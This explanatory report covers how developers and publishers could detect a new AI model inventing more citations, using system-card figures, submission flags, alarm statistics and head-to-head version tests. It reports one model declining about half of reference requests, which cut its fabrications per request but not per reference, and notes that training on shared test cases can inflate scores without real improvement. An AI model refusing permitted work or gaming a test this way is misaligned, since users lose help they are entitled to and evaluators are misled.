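Developers compare new versions with old ones before release, but the figures they publish mostly cover factual errors in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI removed identifying details, ran the new model on these conversations, and counted how many responses contained any error and how many repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

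The card's section on hallucinations has no separate figure for invented references. The test probably contains too few of them anyway, because users report only the errors they notice.

Anthropic's tests have a similar gap. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, wrong citations count as factual hallucinations, but one of the main tests consists of difficult factual questions that the model answers without web search. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, so wrong guesses lower it but admitting uncertainty does not. Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

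General tests can show that a model has got worse. Aigazine reports that in OpenAI's tests, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect. The rate rose to 1.5% for its replacement, GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Such rates are comparable only within one test. For example, an earlier OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, put GPT-5 Thinking's rate at 4.5%.

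Even a single test can give different results from one hour to the next. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the company's launch announcement. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies, then 2%, then 4.2% again. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and the software around it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card did not give the number of test items. An outsider would find it hard to distinguish a change of settings from a regression that doubled the error rate from 2% to 4%.

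### How late the signal would arrive

Zhao and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the steepest rise in hallucinated references had begun in mid-2024, almost two years earlier. Their data ended in August 2025, so analysis and writing account for about nine months of that delay.

A routine audit of published papers would be faster but still slow. Suppose an author collects references two months before submitting, and the paper is published 100 to 200 days later. The Columbia audit of science and engineering papers came out about seven months after the last papers it covered. With the same delay, an audit would appear 12 to 16 months after the author collected the references, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of tests on Thai law, already included a GPT-6.1 model in November.

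Checking manuscripts at submission removes all the delay after the first two months. But a sudden regression would still look gradual, because manuscripts submitted on the same day contain references collected at different times. If authors collect references evenly over the six months before submission, only about a twelfth of the references in manuscripts submitted in the first month after a model's release will have been collected since the release. A regression that eventually adds 60 flagged manuscripts a month would add 5 in the first month and 25 in the third.

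### Which model invented the reference

Flags from integrity checks are of little use to a developer who can't tell whether its own model caused them. Most authors don't disclose AI use. Those who do may name only "ChatGPT", which has run on many different models, or a writing app built on another company's model.

At the JAMA Network, authors declared AI use in 4.2% of manuscripts in May 2025. At that rate, 50,000 submissions would include 2,100 disclosures. If 400 of these named the same model version and one in 277 of those manuscripts had a fabricated reference, the publisher would find one or two cases a month. If the model fabricated references twice as often, the publisher would find about three.

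Without a disclosure of AI use, the invented reference itself is the main clue. Spennemann (2026), in *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, studied the non-existent work attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva, using 137 papers found through Google and Google Scholar. The false references combined real authors, journals, dates and keywords in recurring patterns, and nearly 30% were duplicates. In ten AI-written essays on the same subject, he found that 9.2% of the references were hallucinated, and one exactly matched the most common version of the false reference.

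The study shows that invented references are predictable enough to recur, but this makes them less useful for identifying a model. Two identical entries may come from one model, from two models that learned the same patterns, or from one author copying another. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) describes how Ben Williamson, one of the two scholars falsely credited, has followed the reference through the papers that cite it. A chatbot with web search may also have found the reference online.

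Rerunning a model suspected of fabricating a reference is unlikely to produce the same fabrication. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 published passages that had contained a fabricated reference, removed the reference and asked each model to supply it. The models' answers hardly resembled the published fabrications. The average similarity of the titles was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.1% of the identifiers matched. The team did not know the original prompts, and may not have tested some of the models responsible. Even so, a developer cannot rule out its model as the source just because a rerun gives a different reference.

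Hallucinated references from different models must share many of the same signs, because Naser's classifier could usually detect those from a model it had not been trained on.

Invented names may reveal more about which model wrote a text. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to describe fictional experts. Claude often used the names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, while Gemini tended to use Aris Thorne and GPT tended to use Elara Voss. Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers to one set of prompts but only 6% of Sonnet 4.6's, so the name can also hint at the version. It was also the most frequent author name among 1,655 records on the repository Zenodo that were listed as coming from two journals that do not exist.

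These percentages are rough, because each version answered only 30 prompts of each type, so 6% means two answers. The method also works better on whole papers with invented authors than on invented references, which often use the names of real researchers. An unfamiliar name in a reference could support other evidence about where the reference came from, but would rarely be enough alone.

### When an alarm would sound

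Suppose a group of publishers receives 50,000 manuscripts a month, and one in 277 has a confirmed fabricated reference. The publishers would expect to flag about 181 manuscripts a month, with a standard deviation (the typical variation due to chance) of about 13. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average, at about 221 manuscripts, would almost never go off by chance alone.

If one model causes a fifth of the flags, about 36, and a new version fabricates references twice as often, the expected monthly total rises to 217, which is below the alarm threshold of 221. Because the count varies, it would still reach the threshold in roughly two months out of five.

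More data would help. Doubling a model's rate brings the expected total up to the alarm level only if the model causes at least the share of flags given in the last column of this table.

| Manuscripts | Expected flags | Alarm level | Expected flags if a model causing a fifth of them doubles its rate | Smallest detectable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in one month | 181 | 221 | 217 | 22% |
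| 150,000 over three months | 542 | 611 | 650 | 13% |
| 600,000 over a year | 2,166 | 2,305 | 2,599 | 6% |
| 200,000 in one month | 722 | 802 | 866 | 11% |

The last row uses the monthly volume that STM reports for its Integrity Hub. If all the publishers on the Hub pooled their results, they could detect the regression in the example within a month of its full effect. A year of data would let them detect smaller changes, but the developer might have released several newer models by then.

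The 50,000 manuscripts, the model's share and the doubling are illustrative. The rate of one in 277 comes from published biomedical papers, and submissions probably contain more fabricated references. If one submission in 28 contained a fabricated reference, a month of 50,000 manuscripts would be enough to detect a doubling in flags from a model that had caused only 7% of them.

The underlying trend is a bigger obstacle than chance. The example assumes that the count would otherwise stay level, but the *Lancet* audit found that the share of affected papers rose from one in 458 in 2025 to one in 277 in early 2026, or by 7% to 8% a month between the midpoints of the two periods. If flags at submission grew as fast, the count would rise from 181 to about 225 in three months and set off the alarm without any model getting worse. The publishers could raise the alarm level in line with the trend,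 but they might then miss a regression that showed up gradually.

The example also assumes that someone has confirmed every flag. At the 1% false-alarm rate used in an earlier example, software would flag about a third of sound manuscripts, or some 16,500 a month. The standard deviation would be about 105, so nobody would notice 36 additional true cases. Checking the flagged references by hand would mean looking up about 20,000 entries a month, which would take about 125 people working at the pace of Xu and colleagues' checkers.

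Several publishers told *Nature* that they were exploring outside tools or building their own, so the software is also changing. Each time a publisher switches tools, the number of flags may jump for that reason alone.

Paper mills can distort the count too. A mill that submitted 40 manuscripts with fabricated references in one month would add more flags than the regression in the example. Publishers could reduce this problem by grouping manuscripts that share authors or invented references, but this would miss mills that vary both.

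### More users or a worse model

Even a perfect count of fabricated references would not show how often a model invents them, because a developer would also need to know how many references authors took from the model. In the example, if twice as many authors used an unchanged model, the total would rise to 217, the same as when the model's fabrication rate doubled. A model that had improved could also trigger a warning if its use grew fast enough.

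These causes are hard to separate afterwards, as the rise in mid-2024 shows. Authors may have needed time to start using chatbots for references. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the products changed, as developers added web search and research assistants that collect citations automatically. Their counts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Drug regulators have to work without a denominator as well. Agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration collect reports of suspected side effects, but these don't show how many people took a drug without any trouble. More reports may mean that a drug is more dangerous or only that it is more popular. One solution is to compare the mix of complaints. Let *a* be the number of reports about a drug that mention a particular side effect and *n* the number of all reports about that drug. Let *c* and *m* be the corresponding numbers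 for all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is then:

*PRR* = (*a* / *n*) / (*c* / *m*)

If 20 of 200 reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 2,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs, the ratio is 10% divided by 2%, or 5. If twice as many people took the drug, both *a* and *n* would roughly double and the ratio would stay the same.

Publishers could calculate a similar ratio if editors also recorded other signs of careless AI use, such as a chatbot's remarks left in the text. An unusually high share of fabricated references among one model's faults would then be suspicious, however popular the model was. But the model behind a fabricated reference is seldom identified, whereas reports of side effects name the suspected drug. The ratio also wouldn't change if a model got worse in a way that made all the faults more common by the same proportion.

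Publishers have one advantage over drug regulators, because they also see the manuscripts without problems. If every author named the model they used, publishers could calculate the share of manuscripts with fabricated references for each model. That share would still depend partly on how carefully authors check their references.

Regulators can use a high ratio only to decide where to look, and they need other studies to measure the risk itself. A chatbot developer can do this kind of follow-up much more easily, by giving two versions of a model the same task.

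### Testing two versions directly

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson describe such a test at Princeton University. They gave the same set of about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the models behind the free version of ChatGPT, then looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in two legal databases. The early GPT-4o models did much better than the GPT-3.5 models, but GPT-5.1 then did significantly worse, hallucinating 6.57% of its citations (*p* = 0.001).

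The result would remain significant after a standard correction, with *p* at about 0.007, even if the team had made seven comparisons and reported only the most striking. The correction allows for the chance that one of the eight versions looked worse by luck. GPT-5.1 also did worse than GPT-5 in OpenAI's general tests, although those probably covered a different variant of GPT-5.1.

The Princeton test needed far less data than an alarm based on manuscripts would. Its sample of about 1,000 citations per version would be enough to detect a rise from 3% to 6% at three standard deviations if the citations were independent. But citations in the same document tend to share a subject and a prompt, so a test needs more citations, preferably from more prompts.

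The best models now invent so few citations that detecting an increase takes a larger test. *NitiBench+* had 33 models answer questions about Thai law from memory and checked every section they cited against a collection of statutes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented only 0.2% of the sections they cited. To detect a doubling of that rate at the same standard, a developer would need about 13,500 citations from each version. That is still feasible because a program can look up the citations and the developer does not have to wait for anyone to publish.

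Software can also check citations that are harder to look up. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) presents a test set of 4,499 legal citations, 1,107 of which contain an error. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 caught all the non-existent cases when it could search legal databases and the web. But it caught only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers, mainly because free databases often lack the official pagination.

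A developer also has to decide how to treat a model that declines to answer, because a model that declined every request would never fabricate a reference. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, which produced the 55% average reported in September, Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated a reference in 10.2% of its responses, the lowest rate of all 26 models. But it declined 52.1% of the requests, and it fabricated 21.3% of the references it did supply. The older Opus 4.6 seldom declined, and the study's figures imply that it fabricated between 13% and 22% of its references. The newer model therefore gave users fewer fabricated references per request, but perhaps no fewer per reference supplied.

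Direct tests miss much of what happens in real use. Authors paste in half-finished manuscripts, ask follow-up questions and use writing apps that add their own instructions. Topaz and colleagues tested the models without web search. *NitiBench+* gave models a search tool, and the results depended on whether they used it. All 13 proprietary models invented almost none of the sections they cited, while a group of small Thai models that seldom or never searched invented 2.0% to 23.8%. If an update made a chatbot search less often, it could invent more references even though its memory had not changed, and a test without search would not reveal this.

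A fixed set of prompts can also become too easy, as the 2023 prompts in the Stanford re-test largely have for the newest models. And a test of the newest model does not cover the older ones that some people still use.

Testing a model on its own doesn't show how many of its mistakes users will catch. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document and choose less familiar ones, which can take longer to check. Readers may therefore have more checking to do even if a newer model fabricates less often.

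### Turning publishers' flags into test questions

Publishers could help with these weaknesses by supplying real cases. The most workable arrangement would have four steps:

1. A publisher checks references at submission, and a person confirms that a flagged work does not exist.
2. The publisher asks the authors which chatbot or app they used, in which month, and whether it searched the web.
3. Publishers pool the invented references, so that they can recognise one that appears in several manuscripts and count it as a single case until they know whether the authors copied it.
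4. The developer writes a prompt based on each case and runs it several times on the old and new versions, with the same settings, then compares how often each version invents a reference.

In the last step, the developer knows how many references it requested and received, so it has the missing denominator for a fabrication rate. Which chatbot invented the original reference also matters less, because a case that began with another company's chatbot can still be a good test question, even if neither version repeats that reference.

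The 50 passages with known fabrications in the study by Topaz and colleagues already work much like this. But the study used only 69 passages in total, so the results for individual models were uncertain even though the models answered each prompt repeatedly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, got every part of the reference right in 54.6% of its responses, with a 95% confidence interval from 41.8% to 66.9%. A steady supply of new passages would narrow that range, while running the same ones more often would hardly change it.

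Developers should not compare the new version's results with the original failures, because the collection contains only cases where some model invented a reference. If the old version fabricates references 30% of the time on these prompts, a new version that performs the same will get about 70% of them right, which may look like a great improvement over a collection of failures. Developers can avoid this mistake by running the old version again on the same prompts. The test should also include ordinary passages, as Topaz and colleagues' did, because a model may improve on known problem cases and get worse elsewhere.

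None of this would require a new kind of testing. OpenAI already reuses conversations in which users reported errors. Before releasing Astra, it also simulated how the model would handle more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, to look for undesirable behaviour, and compared the results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. References from publishers would add errors that users had missed.

### Privacy, blame and incentives

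Manuscripts are confidential, so publishers could not simply send them to an AI company. They could instead share just the invented reference and a general description of the claim it supported, but even an invented title may reveal the subject of unpublished work, particularly when a chatbot has built it from the author's own words. Publishers would therefore need authors' permission or have to wait until the paper was public.

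A developer could identify some cases with much more certainty by searching its stored conversations for the invented title. If the title first appeared in a chatbot's answer shortly before the manuscript reached the journal, there would be little doubt that it came from the chatbot. But the search would go through many people's private conversations to trace one person's mistake. A search that found nothing would not rule out the model as the source, because the user may have deleted the conversation or the company may have agreed not to keep it.

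Sharing flagged references with a developer also carries legal risks. Resnik and Hosseini argue that a hallucinated citation can sometimes amount to provable research misconduct under US federal rules. A publisher that included the author's name might therefore be making a serious accusation, and some flagged references are real. Publishers would be safer removing authors' names and sharing only cases that a person had confirmed.

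Authors have good reason not to say which chatbot they used. Someone facing a penalty such as arXiv's one-year ban gains nothing by confirming that a chatbot caused the problem. Publishers would probably get more honest answers if they asked after deciding on the manuscript and promised not to use the answers against the author. Those who answered would still not be representative, so their replies would be more useful for designing tests than for comparing developers.

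Developers might welcome the test questions but not want the results published. Publishers might not want to reveal how many fabricated references they receive. If a developer trained its next model on the shared cases, the model could do well on them without becoming more reliable on others. OpenAI guards against this in its tests of resistance to harmful requests by taking half the prompts from an attacking program that it did not use to create training data.

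An independent body could do the same for references by keeping half the cases secret and running the tests itself. STM would be a good choice to collect the cases because many publishers already use its Hub, though a university group might be better able to publish an unfavourable result. Either would need developers to keep old versions of their models available long enough to compare them with new ones.
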